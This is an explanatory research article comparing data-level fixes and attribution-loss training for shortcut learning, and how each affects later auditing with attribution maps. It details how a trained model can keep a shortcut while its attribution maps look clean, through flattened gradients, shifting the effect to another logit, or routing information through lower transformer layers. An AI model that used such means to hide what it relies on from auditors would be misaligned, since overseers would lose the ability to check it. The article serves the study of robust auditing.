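# Fixing shortcuts through data or through attribution losses: what each leaves for auditing

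## Shortcuts, attribution maps and the two kinds of fix

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the labels in the training data but has no part in the intended task. Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to predict labels from such features. Developers who find a shortcut can repair the model in two broad ways. They can change the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label, or they can add a term to the training objective that penalises the model whenever an attribution map puts weight on the shortcut. An attribution map scores each part of an input for how much it mattered to the model's output. People also use these maps to check finished models, so the choice of repair affects what a later check can find.

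### A coloured square in the corner

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted small pictures of clothing, in ten classes, at random places on photographic backgrounds and put a coloured square in the upper-left corner. The colour matched the garment's class with an adjustable probability of up to 95%. If red usually goes with coats, a network trained on these images can learn the shape of a coat, which appears at different sizes, angles and positions, or it can learn that red in one fixed spot means "coat". The second rule, the shortcut, is much simpler and nearly as accurate.

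Ordinary testing misses this because developers usually measure accuracy on a held-out part of the data they collected. Those images carry the same squares, so a network that relies on the square gets them right. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore made two test sets, one with the colours matched as in training and one with the colours assigned at random. As they strengthened the match in the training data, accuracy rose on the first set and fell on the second. A developer with only the first set would have thought the model was improving. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) report results for a similar clothing task with grey squares in the corners. Accuracy was 99.5% on the training images and 58.3% on test images with randomised shades, compared with 89.1% for the same kind of network when the data had no squares.

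Real data sets contain such squares too. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a standard classifier on a public collection of skin-lesion photographs in which 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones show a coloured calibration patch. Its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly called benign, was 0.750 on the full test set and 0.537 without the patch images. Some of that gap may come from the lesions rather than the patches, since patches may occur more often beside easy cases. To isolate the effect of the patches, Nauta and colleagues painted skin over them in the benign test images, and specificity on those images fell from 0.999 to 0.788. When they pasted patches into malignant images, sensitivity, the share of cancers the classifier caught, fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

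All of these tests depend on someone already suspecting the patch. Friedrich and colleagues point out that accuracy can stand in for "right reasons" only where the shortcut is known and the test set lacks it. With an attribution map, the person checking can see where the weight falls without having guessed the shortcut in advance. After training against the known patches in the same skin-lesion data, Friedrich and colleagues saw from the maps that the model was now using the dark corners of some photographs, which they had not been looking for.

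### How explainers compute a map

An explainer is any method that produces attribution maps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline input. The baseline, such as an all-black image, represents the absence of evidence. Not every explainer uses an explicit baseline, and explainers differ a good deal in what they count as a contribution.

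Input gradients give the simplest attribution map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use a linear function to approximate the network's score for a class near a given image. The function's weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and the map shows their absolute values. A pixel gets a high value if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass.

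A gradient can be zero at a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone moved the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

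The scores then sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, and x receives the full score of 1 in the example. A red square that has already pushed the probability of "coat" close to its maximum is much like x = 2.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's last convolutional layer. This layer consists of feature maps, coarse grids that show where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map has few cells (14 by 14 for the networks in the original paper), so it must be stretched to cover the image, and its edges are vague.

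Occlusion uses no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. Covering a Pomeranian's face in one photograph lowered that probability and changed the predicted label to "tennis ball", since the photograph also contained a ball.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple, readable model around a single prediction. For an image, it usually cuts the image into segments of similar pixels, hides random subsets of them, records the original model's output each time and fits a weighted linear model to the results. Each segment's score is its coefficient in the linear model. Dembinsky and colleagues, for instance, ask for 32 segments and use 256 random maskings per image.

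Occlusion and LIME make large changes to the input and measure how the score changes, which is closer to what most people mean by "mattered". But an image with a grey hole in it resembles nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Both methods are also slow. On small digit images, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports 1.54 seconds per explanation for LIME and 0.000045 seconds for input gradients. Gradients are therefore the practical choice for computing a map for every example at every training step. Training also requires the map to be differentiable, so that the optimiser can adjust the weights to change it.

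### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

Labels alone often don't determine which rule a model should learn. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) illustrates this with a borrowed parable. A father on a motorway bridge points out sports cars to his son, who then shouts "sports car" at an old red Beetle because all the sports cars had been red. The boy needed to be told that colour was irrelevant, since seeing more red sports cars would not have corrected him.

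The method of Ross and colleagues supplies that word as a mask. For each training example n and input feature d, a person sets A<sub>nd</sub> to 1 if the feature should not matter and to 0 otherwise. The network, with weights θ, then minimises

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

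where y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 for the correct class k and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the network gives to class k. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The last is a routine penalty on large weights. The middle term is the new one. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the classes, takes the derivative of that sum with respect to each pixel inside the mask, and squares it. Pixels outside the mask contribute nothing. In the clothing example the mask covers the corner, and the loss goes up whenever a slight change in the colour of the square would move the summed log-probabilities.

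The penalty shrinks gradients in regions the mask marks as irrelevant but does not encourage large gradients on the garment. Ross and colleagues chose this because even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the image is far from the decision boundary, and the right size isn't known in advance. They summed over classes because training was slightly more stable than with the predicted class alone. Not every image needs a mask, since an all-zero mask makes the penalty zero for that image.

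λ<sub>1</sub> is hard to set by the usual method, which is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation data. If the validation images carry the shortcut too, this method may well favour no penalty at all. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ<sub>1</sub> until the classification term and the penalty have about the same magnitude, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Far above that, the classification term becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing.

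Later methods also minimise a prediction loss plus λ times a measure of disagreement between an attribution map and a human mask. Some use Grad-CAM instead of the input gradient to produce the map. Some reward attribution on the object, whereas Ross and colleagues penalise attribution outside it. Any such disagreement term is an attribution loss, and the explainer that produces its map is the guided explainer. A held-out explainer is one that is not used in training, only to check the result.

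Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then forcing them to agree with expert knowledge should correct the behaviour as well as the map. The argument depends on that condition. They call input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model", which is true in the sense that the gradient is computed from the model alone. But they also call them first-order explanations, which describe the effect of very small changes. A user of the clothing classifier cares about a large change, from a red square to a blue one. Small changes in colour around either red or blue can leave the network's output the same, even though it gives different answers for the two colours.

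The first experiments nevertheless gave good results, and they tested behaviour directly. In Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner whose shade encodes the digit, an unguided network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on test images with random shades. Penalising attribution to the squares raised accuracy on those test images to about 96%, the level the same architecture reached on ordinary digits. A second experiment used tiny synthetic images that could be classified perfectly by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule on every restart. When attribution to the corners was penalised, it learned the top-row rule, even though only about 5% of the images had masks. These results show that an attribution loss can change what a model relies on, but not that it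 does so in general or that anyone could tell from the attribution map whether it had.

### Changing the data instead

A data-level fix changes the training examples or their weights and does not compute an attribution map in the loss. Developers can blank out the region that holds the shortcut, or replace it, as Nauta and colleagues did when they painted skin over the calibration patches and retrained. They can add counterexamples, which are copies of training images with the right label and the marked region randomised or otherwise altered, so that the same coat appears with squares of many colours. Or they can leave the pixels alone and reweight groups of examples, giving the few coats with a blue square more influence than the many with a red one. Masking and counterexamples can use the same human mask as an attribution loss, and a person may well have drawn that mask after looking at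 an attribution map. But they only change the images the optimiser trains on, while an attribution loss adds a penalty on the map to what the optimiser minimises. Ross and colleagues objected to deleting marked features outright because human masks are often imprecise, and a soft penalty tolerates a badly drawn mask better than deletion does.

### Plausible, faithful, or reliant on the patch

A map's plausibility is its agreement with what a human thinks should matter, and its fidelity is its agreement with what the output in fact depends on. These two properties are easy to confuse with each other and with a third, which is what the network itself relies on. Suppose a network reads the corner square, and a map of it puts all its weight on the corner. The map has high fidelity but low plausibility, because people expect the garment to matter. A different map of the same network with all its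 weight on the coat would have higher plausibility and lower fidelity, but the network would still read the square.

A model's reliance on a feature is how much its predictions change when that feature changes or disappears, and it can be measured without an attribution map. One test is to turn the red square blue and see whether the answer is still "coat". Another is to show the network the square alone on a blank background and count how often it still names the matching class. Nauta and colleagues measured reliance by pasting patches next to cancers.

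Dembinsky and colleagues quantify the other two. They measure plausibility as the share of the map's total weight that falls inside the garment's outline. To measure fidelity, they overwrite pixels in order of score and compare how soon the prediction changes when they start with the highest scores and when they start with the lowest. High fidelity doesn't show that a model behaves well, because, as they observe, an unrepaired model can score very well on this measure precisely when its map highlights the patch.

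An audit checks, after training, whether the model relies on a shortcut. Auditors still use attribution maps for this. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes a procedure that computes maps for the model under audit, a model trained to predict a sensitive attribute, and a baseline model. It then subtracts what the baseline explains from the first two sets of maps and scores shortcut alignment from the remainder. Whether auditors assess maps by eye or by formula, they need the map to show the shortcut if the model still uses it.

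In a model that nobody has repaired, a blank corner in the attribution map is evidence that the model ignores that corner only if the explainer is faithful. An attribution loss adds a second condition, because the loss falls whenever the corner of the map goes blank, even if the model still uses that part of the image. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure people optimise directly tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. A data-level fix does not optimise the map, but it does change the model, and the explainer may be no better at describing the new one.

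## How a model can satisfy an attribution loss and keep the shortcut

Training can shrink the attribution scores inside the mask towards zero either by removing the network's reliance on the coloured square or by changing how the network's output responds to the square so that the guided explainer stops scoring it.

Keeping the shortcut may well give a lower total loss. If the square's colour matches the label in 95% of the training images, a network that stops using the colour loses accuracy on those images, which raises the classification term. A network that still uses the colour, but in a way that the attribution map doesn't show, avoids this increase.

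### Which form of Goodhart's law applies

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe how optimisation can make the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Here the goal is for the model to rely little on the shortcut, and the proxy is an attribution map that assigns the shortcut little importance. If the two go together in networks trained on labels alone, auditors can learn something about the model's reliance from the map. An attribution loss optimises the map directly, so that relationship may no longer hold.

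Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the relationship between a measure and the goal it stands in for can fail. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the optimiser's intervention breaks the relationship, and in adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals breaks it.

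The causal form of Goodhart's law fits an attribution loss best, specifically the variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the grades without teaching the students anything. The extremal form also fits. Their example of that form is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed the gauge was designed for. Networks with almost no gradient in the corner of any training image may be just as far outside the range where people learned to trust attribution maps. If a developer instead trained fifty networks on labels alone and kept the one with the smallest gradient in the corner, there could be regressional and extremal effects but no metric manipulation, because no optimiser had adjusted a network to change its map.

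Only the adversarial form of failure requires an agent with its own goals, so an attribution loss can fail without one. Gradient descent computes a small change in the weights that would lower the loss, then applies it. The network needs no representation of an auditor, and the developer may sincerely want the shortcut gone. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, as several research groups have shown for common kinds of attribution map.

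How badly a proxy fails depends on the errors it makes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, the law holds in a strong form, where increases in the measure at its highest values go with decreases in the goal. In an audit, the strong form would make an exceptionally clean attribution map a bad sign. Even without the strong form, an attribution loss can undermine an audit by making sound models and shortcut models both produce clean maps, so that the auditor can't use the maps to tell them apart.

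The earlier *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) applied the law to the scores researchers use to rank explanation methods for language tasks. It addressed the risk that people could game the rankings, which is a different problem from a model's attribution map no longer describing the model.

### A response that is steep only where there are no images

Suppose the square has only two colours, red (s = +1) and blue (s = −1), and the network has to decide between "coat" and "not coat". Its logit is the raw score for "coat", before the network converts it to a probability. The square adds this amount to the logit:

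$$g(s) = a\,\frac{\tanh(ks)}{\tanh(k)}$$

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Dividing by tanh(k) ensures that g(1) = a and g(−1) = −a for every k. So a sets how much the network relies on the colour, and k only sets how abruptly the response changes between blue and red. Flipping the colour changes the logit by 2a, whatever k is. If a = 2 and the garment gives no evidence either way, turning the square from red to blue lowers the probability of "coat" from 88% to 12%.

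The input gradient at the two colours does depend on k:

$$g'(\pm 1) = \frac{2ak}{\sinh(2k)}$$

| k | Gradient at s = ±1 | Squared gradient | Change in logit when s flips | Integrated gradients at s = 1, from s = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55a | 0.30a² | 2a | a |
| 2 | 0.15a | 0.021a² | 2a | a |
| 3 | 0.030a | 0.00088a² | 2a | a |
| 5 | 0.0009a | 0.0000008a² | 2a | a |

Raising k from 1 to 5 divides the squared gradient by about 370,000. Getting the same reduction at k = 1 by relying less on the colour would require cutting a to about a six-hundredth of its value. That would raise the classification term, since the colour helps to predict the training labels. Raising k leaves the classification term unchanged, because every training image has s = +1 or s = −1, and changing k doesn't change g at either value.

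The response still has to rise by 2a over a distance of 2, so its average slope between blue and red is always a. At k = 5 the slope is about 5a at s = 0, halfway between the two colours. The penalty doesn't apply there because there are no training images at that point.

Gradient descent on the combined loss would raise k and, at first, lower a. As k grows, the attribution penalty shrinks, and the classification term can push a back up. The routine penalty on large weights counteracts the increase in k only slightly. If k is the input weight of a single tanh unit, going from 1 to 5 adds 24 to the sum of squared weights. Ross and colleagues multiplied that sum by 0.0001, so the increase would add 0.0024 to the loss. They multiplied the squared gradients by 1,000.

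Their penalty uses log-probabilities rather than logits, but the flattening shrinks it as well. With two classes and probability p for "coat", the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to the logit is 1 − 2p. The penalised quantity is therefore (1 − 2p)·g′(s), which is never larger in magnitude than g′(s). Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) note more generally in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that the log-probability gradient is more stable than the plain input gradient but still suffers from saturation, so it may miss important features.

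Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, so from s = 0 they give the red square a score of a for every k. An auditor who used them as a held-out explainer would find the shortcut that the gradient map misses. A developer could also put them in the loss, where the penalty would be a² for every k and would fall only if the model relied less on the square. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, recommend training on attributions with the completeness property for this reason.

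Integrated gradients are hard to use in a training loss because they usually take 20 to 300 gradient computations per example. Erion and colleagues reduce this with expected gradients, which draw the baseline at random from the training data and need as little as one extra gradient computation per training step. Random baselines also allow black pixels to receive nonzero scores. With an all-black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero, so a black square would never show up in the attributions, even if the model relied on it.

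Completeness fixes only the sum of an explainer's scores, so a feature that matters can still get a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, although setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. If x₂ were the shortcut, a penalty on its integrated gradient would be zero at this input.

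### Moving the shortcut to another logit

The tanh example depends on the gap between a slope at one point and a change over a distance. Maps of a single logit have a further weakness, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive from the softmax function. A classifier has one logit f<sub>i</sub> for each class, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

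$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change any softmax probability, because the numerator and denominator both gain a factor of e<sup>g(x)</sup>, which cancels. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions on every input and have completely different gradient maps for the same logit.

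Suppose the square contributes 2s to the logit for "coat" and −2s to the logit for "dress", the only other class. Adding −2s to both gives contributions of 0 and −4s. The difference between the logits is still 4s, so the network relies on the square exactly as before, but the "coat" logit no longer depends on it. Gradient, integrated-gradients and occlusion maps are therefore all blank in the corner if they explain the "coat" logit and not the probability. The shortcut would still show up in a map of the "dress" logit, with twice its former score.

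Srinivas and Fleuret point out that much interpretability work uses single logits, including the papers that introduced input-gradient maps and Grad-CAM. They advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients where possible.

This method does not work against the penalty of Ross and colleagues, which uses gradients of log-probabilities. A log-probability is a logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so adding the same function to every logit changes neither the log-probability nor its gradient. It also leaves the gradient of the classification loss unchanged.

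Srinivas and Fleuret show in their supplement that loss gradients have a different weakness, because they can change a lot when the loss barely changes. Adding a ripple ε·sin(mx) with a small height ε and a high frequency m changes the loss by at most ε, but can change its slope at each pixel by as much as m times ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10. In principle, then, a ripple too small to affect any prediction could cancel the slope that a shortcut leaves at the training images.

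They also observe that loss gradients are close to zero for examples the network classifies with high confidence, so training noise can easily obscure them. Ross and colleagues' method reduces this problem by using the gradient of the log-probabilities summed over classes. In the two-class example with p = 0.99 for the correct class, the loss gradient has magnitude 0.01 times g′(s), while the gradient of the summed log-probabilities has magnitude 0.98 times g′(s). The sum therefore keeps the shortcut detectable when the prediction is confident, but it doesn't help if g′(s) is itself close to zero.

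### Whether training finds such solutions

Even if a model can satisfy an attribution loss and keep the shortcut, gradient descent may never reach that solution. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, and much of it comes from very small problems.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, trained a small network on points in a plane, where the horizontal coordinate was legitimate and the vertical one was the nuisance. They penalised the gradient in the vertical direction. Without weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point, which satisfied the penalty, but it curved between the points, so the predicted class still depended on the nuisance. The trained network thus behaved much like the tanh example. With strong weight decay, the boundary straightened.

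They also proved a result for Gaussian processes, a method of fitting functions in which the user chooses in advance how smooth the function should be. They required the slope with respect to the nuisance to be exactly zero at every training point, so the fitted function satisfies the attribution loss perfectly. Its value can still change when the nuisance changes, and their lower bound on that change shrinks only if the function is very smooth. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but it shows a trade-off. Making the whole function smoother keeps it flatter with respect to the nuisance between training points, but also limits how well the model can fit the features it is supposed to use.

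Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, looked for the same failure and didn't find it. They fitted a network to 100 noisy samples of a sine curve and penalised the gradient at those samples. A staircase function, flat at every sample and steep between samples, would have satisfied the penalty. Instead, the network became smoother everywhere, and at the best setting its error fell to a tenth of the unpenalised network's. To check that the network could represent a staircase, they gave it each sample twice, 0.001 apart and with the same target value, and it learned the step-like function. They concluded that the optimisation process, not a lack of capacity, had kept the network from learning the staircase under the penalty.

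The penalty is harder to evade in their setting than it would be with a shortcut. With 100 samples on an interval of length 2, the average gap is about 0.02, so a staircase would need many steps. A two-colour square needs only one, in the gap between the colours, where there is no data. Their penalty also applies equally to the whole input, whereas an attribution loss applies only to a region that the classification term rewards the network for using.

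The activation function may matter too. Varga and colleagues used networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Two of these units can form a ramp that is steep between blue and red and exactly flat at both. But Varga and colleagues note that in these networks the gradient penalty never updates the biases, the constants that help set where each unit switches on. The penalty changes only the weights, and the simplest way to flatten an active slope is to shrink them, which also reduces reliance on the shortcut.

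Research on adversarial robustness, which studies how well a model withstands small changes designed to fool it, offers a parallel. In gradient masking, a model's gradients become uninformative, so attacks guided by them fail even though the model is still easy to fool. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay, 2019) found that penalising input gradients does not lead to gradient masking. Srinivas and Fleuret found that a network trained with a penalty on the overall size of its gradients produced maps that picked out unimportant pixels better than an ordinary network's maps did, though its accuracy was about 1.4 percentage points lower. Neither penalty singles out a region that predicts the label, so these results apply only in part to attribution losses.

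The Decoy MNIST result supports attribution losses more directly. The grey squares took ten shades, 25 grey levels apart, so the network's output could have been flat at each shade and steep in between, yet the penalty removed most of the reliance on the squares. However, Dembinsky and colleagues measured larger and more consistent improvements in attribution maps than in behaviour. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) go further in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, calling feature-salience methods a poor signal to optimise because they are unreliable, but they keep the explanations in the loss and make them more robust during training.

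Training with an attribution loss sometimes stops the model from using the shortcut, and sometimes only stops the attribution map from highlighting it. The map from the explainer used in the loss may look the same in both cases, so an auditor may not be able to tell them apart from it.

### What a clean map is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much this costs the auditor. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 30% of models of some kind rely on a shortcut, and that nobody has trained on their maps. Among the models with a shortcut, 20% have a map that looks clean, because the explainer misses things. Among the sound models, 90% do. The chance that a model with a clean map has the shortcut is then

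$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.20}{0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.90} \approx 0.09$$

The clean map has cut the chance from 30% to about 9%. Now suppose developers train on the map, after which 95% of the shortcut models and 99% of the sound ones look clean:

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.99} \approx 0.29$$

After the training, a clean map is almost no evidence that a model is sound. Sound models were 4.5 times as likely as shortcut models to produce a clean map before the training, and are only 1.04 times as likely after it. A clean map would count against a model, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law, only if shortcut models produced clean maps more often than sound ones.

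An attribution map that shows the shortcut is still good evidence that the model has it, even after training on the map. In this example, a model with such a map has a 77% chance of having the shortcut without that training and a 68% chance with it. But the training makes such maps rare. Out of 1,000 models, 300 have the shortcut, and the audit flags 240 of those 300 without the training and only 15 with it.

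This comparison is unfair to the attribution loss in one respect. It leaves the share of shortcut models at 30%, although the purpose of the penalty is to lower that share, and in some experiments it did. A data-level fix should lower it too, for instance by randomising the square's colour so that the labels no longer reward a large a. Suppose each fix halves the share to 15%. After a data-level fix, with the clean-map rates still at 20% and 90%, a clean map leaves a chance of

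$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.20}{0.15 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.90} \approx 0.04$$

After an attribution loss, with rates of 95% and 99%, it leaves about 14%. Both repairs helped equally, but only the data-level fix left the auditor a useful way to check whether the repair had worked for a particular model.

An attribution loss could make up for this by removing the shortcut more reliably. It would have to reduce the share of models that use the shortcut to about 4% with almost no help from the map. A developer who could show this by measuring reliance on the shortcut directly would have little need for a clean map.

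The calculation also assumes that a map describes a model as well after a data-level fix as before it, and that the map was informative to begin with. If 70% of untouched shortcut models had clean maps, instead of 20%, a clean map would lower the chance of a shortcut only from 30% to 25%, so training on the map would remove little evidence.

The 95% rate applies to the guided explainer's map. A held-out explainer may keep a rate much closer to 20%, as integrated gradients would in the tanh example. But it may also stop showing the shortcut when the guided explainer does, as every explainer of the "coat" logit does once the shortcut has moved to the "dress" logit.

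## What held-out explainers show after attribution training

Researchers can test whether a held-out explainer is still useful for auditing by training a model against one explainer and then computing maps of the same model with others. If only the map from the explainer used in training improves, the training has probably changed the map more than the model. If every map improves, the model may have changed, or the explainers may share a blind spot. Telling these apart requires testing whether the model still relies on the shortcut.

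### Guiding attention in sentiment classifiers

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) studies classifiers that label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Human masks mark the words that justify the label, such as "brilliant" in a positive review, and the attribution loss rewards weight on those words. Nobody had planted a shortcut in the data. Earlier studies had mostly looked at the attribution maps guided by the loss, found them closer to the human masks after training, and concluded that the classifiers relied more on the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether explainers not guided by the loss showed the same change. They trained on 6,920 sentences and averaged the results over 15 random seeds.

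The classifier in the study is a transformer, a network that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text as a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention weights set how much information each position receives from every other position. The classifier predicts from the top-layer vector at an extra position at the start of the text. The simplest explainer, top-layer attention, scores each token by the top layer's attention weight from this extra position to that token.

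ALTI and DecompX served only as held-out explainers. Both trace each token's contribution through all the layers, using the vectors as well as the attention weights. One version of DecompX also includes the classification head, the final step from the vector to the label. Ferreira and colleagues measured plausibility by AUC, the percent chance that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores would give an AUC of 50.

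| Explainer used for the map | No guidance | Attention guided | Attention guided, constrained | Rollout guided, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX with classification head | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 76.9 |
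| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |
| F1 on test sentences | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 91.1 |

(F1 is an accuracy measure, here with equal weight on both classes. The constrained columns and rollout come up below.)

Guiding top-layer attention raised the attention score from 35.6 to 78.6, while both DecompX scores moved by 0.3 points or less. ALTI rose by 5.5 points, about twice the spread between unguided runs, but some of that rise may come directly from the change in attention weights, which ALTI partly uses. The pattern was similar on 50 business reviews, a kind of text the classifiers had not trained on. The attention score rose from 51.9 to 69.7, while ALTI went from 66.2 to 67.4 and DecompX with the classification head went from 59.5 to 59.1.

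An auditor who looked only at the attention map would conclude that the classifier had learned to use the marked words, but the DecompX maps show no evidence of this.

### How information gets past top-layer attention

By the top layer, the vector at the position of "brilliant" holds information about that word and whatever the lower layers have copied there from other positions. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews mentioning a certain director are usually positive, and the attribution loss rewards attention to "brilliant". A lower layer can copy information about the director's name into the vector at "brilliant". In the top layer, the extra position then takes its information from "brilliant", as the loss rewards, but the prediction still depends on the name.

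Ferreira and colleagues computed plausibility scores separately at each layer. Guiding top-layer attention changed the scores at the top layer but had little effect on those below. They conclude that the classifiers can "hide" implausible computation in lower layers, where the attribution loss doesn't measure it.

Attention rollout is an explainer that takes the lower layers into account. If row i of the matrix A<sub>l</sub> holds the attention weights that position i gives to all positions in layer l, rollout computes

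$$\tilde A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \tilde A_L\,\tilde A_{L-1}\cdots \tilde A_1$$

The identity matrix I stands for the connection that carries each vector unchanged from layer to layer. The map is the row of R for the extra position.

Suppose that in the top layer of a two-layer network, the extra position attends to "brilliant" with weight 0.9 and to itself with weight 0.1. In the lower layer, "brilliant" attends to the director's name with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while the extra position attends only to itself. Top-layer attention then scores "brilliant" at 0.9 and the name at 0. Rollout scores "brilliant" at 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and the name at 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. To lower the name's rollout score, training has to change the lower layer.

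### Guiding an explainer that covers every layer

With the usual sum of a classification loss and an attribution loss, guiding rollout raised rollout's score only from 27.9 to 28.7. Guiding input × gradient (the input gradient multiplied by the input) raised that explainer's score only from 50.7 to 53.8. Much higher scores were possible, since networks that Ferreira and colleagues trained on the attribution loss alone reached 89.4 with rollout and 84.3 with input × gradient. But when they put more weight on the attribution loss, it fell and the classification loss rose, and they had chosen their settings by the classification loss.

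They then trained the model to minimise the classification loss while keeping the attribution loss below a fixed bound, set close to the lowest value that training on the attribution loss alone had reached. Under this constraint, guiding rollout also changed every held-out map. DecompX's score rose from 57.5 to 81.3, and plausibility improved at all layers. Guiding top-layer attention under the same kind of constraint raised its own score to 87.6 but left DecompX at 56.8.

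This is good evidence that an attribution loss can change what a network computes, if the explainer covers the whole network and training gives the loss enough weight. It does not measure reliance directly, which would require deleting the unmarked words and checking whether the predictions hold. Ferreira and colleagues used deletion to compare the explainers' fidelity and found DecompX and ALTI the most faithful. But they tested unguided classifiers, and an explainer that describes those well may describe a guided one less well.

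The constraint also reduced accuracy. Guiding rollout lowered F1 from 94.4 to 91.1 on the test sentences and by about two points on three of the four sets of reviews from other sources. Guiding input × gradient lowered F1 on a set of long film reviews from 91.0 to 75.8, with wide variation between runs, and only about one run in three satisfied both losses. The marked words may not carry enough of the sentiment, so a classifier that has to concentrate on them would lose legitimate evidence along with any shortcuts.

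The amount of accuracy a network loses in attribution training can indicate how hard an explainer is to evade. In a roundup of papers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Quintin proposed a test in which people mask every feature that could help with the task, and training penalises attribution to all of them. A network can then stay accurate only by using features that the explainer misses, so the explainers that reduce accuracy most are the most robust. The constrained experiments are a weaker version of this test because the networks were still free to use the marked words. Constraining top-layer attention did not reduce accuracy (94.5 against 94.4), while constraining rollout reduced it by more than three points, which fits the other evidence that attention is the easier of the two to evade.

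Ferreira and colleagues studied one network and one task, but *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes a similar limit in a different setting. The training there aimed to make the words that influence a language model's answer match those that influence its explanation of that answer. Models tuned with a version of integrated gradients showed negligible or inconsistent gains when measured with LIME, as did models tuned with LIME when measured with that version of integrated gradients.

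### Six repairs on decoy squares

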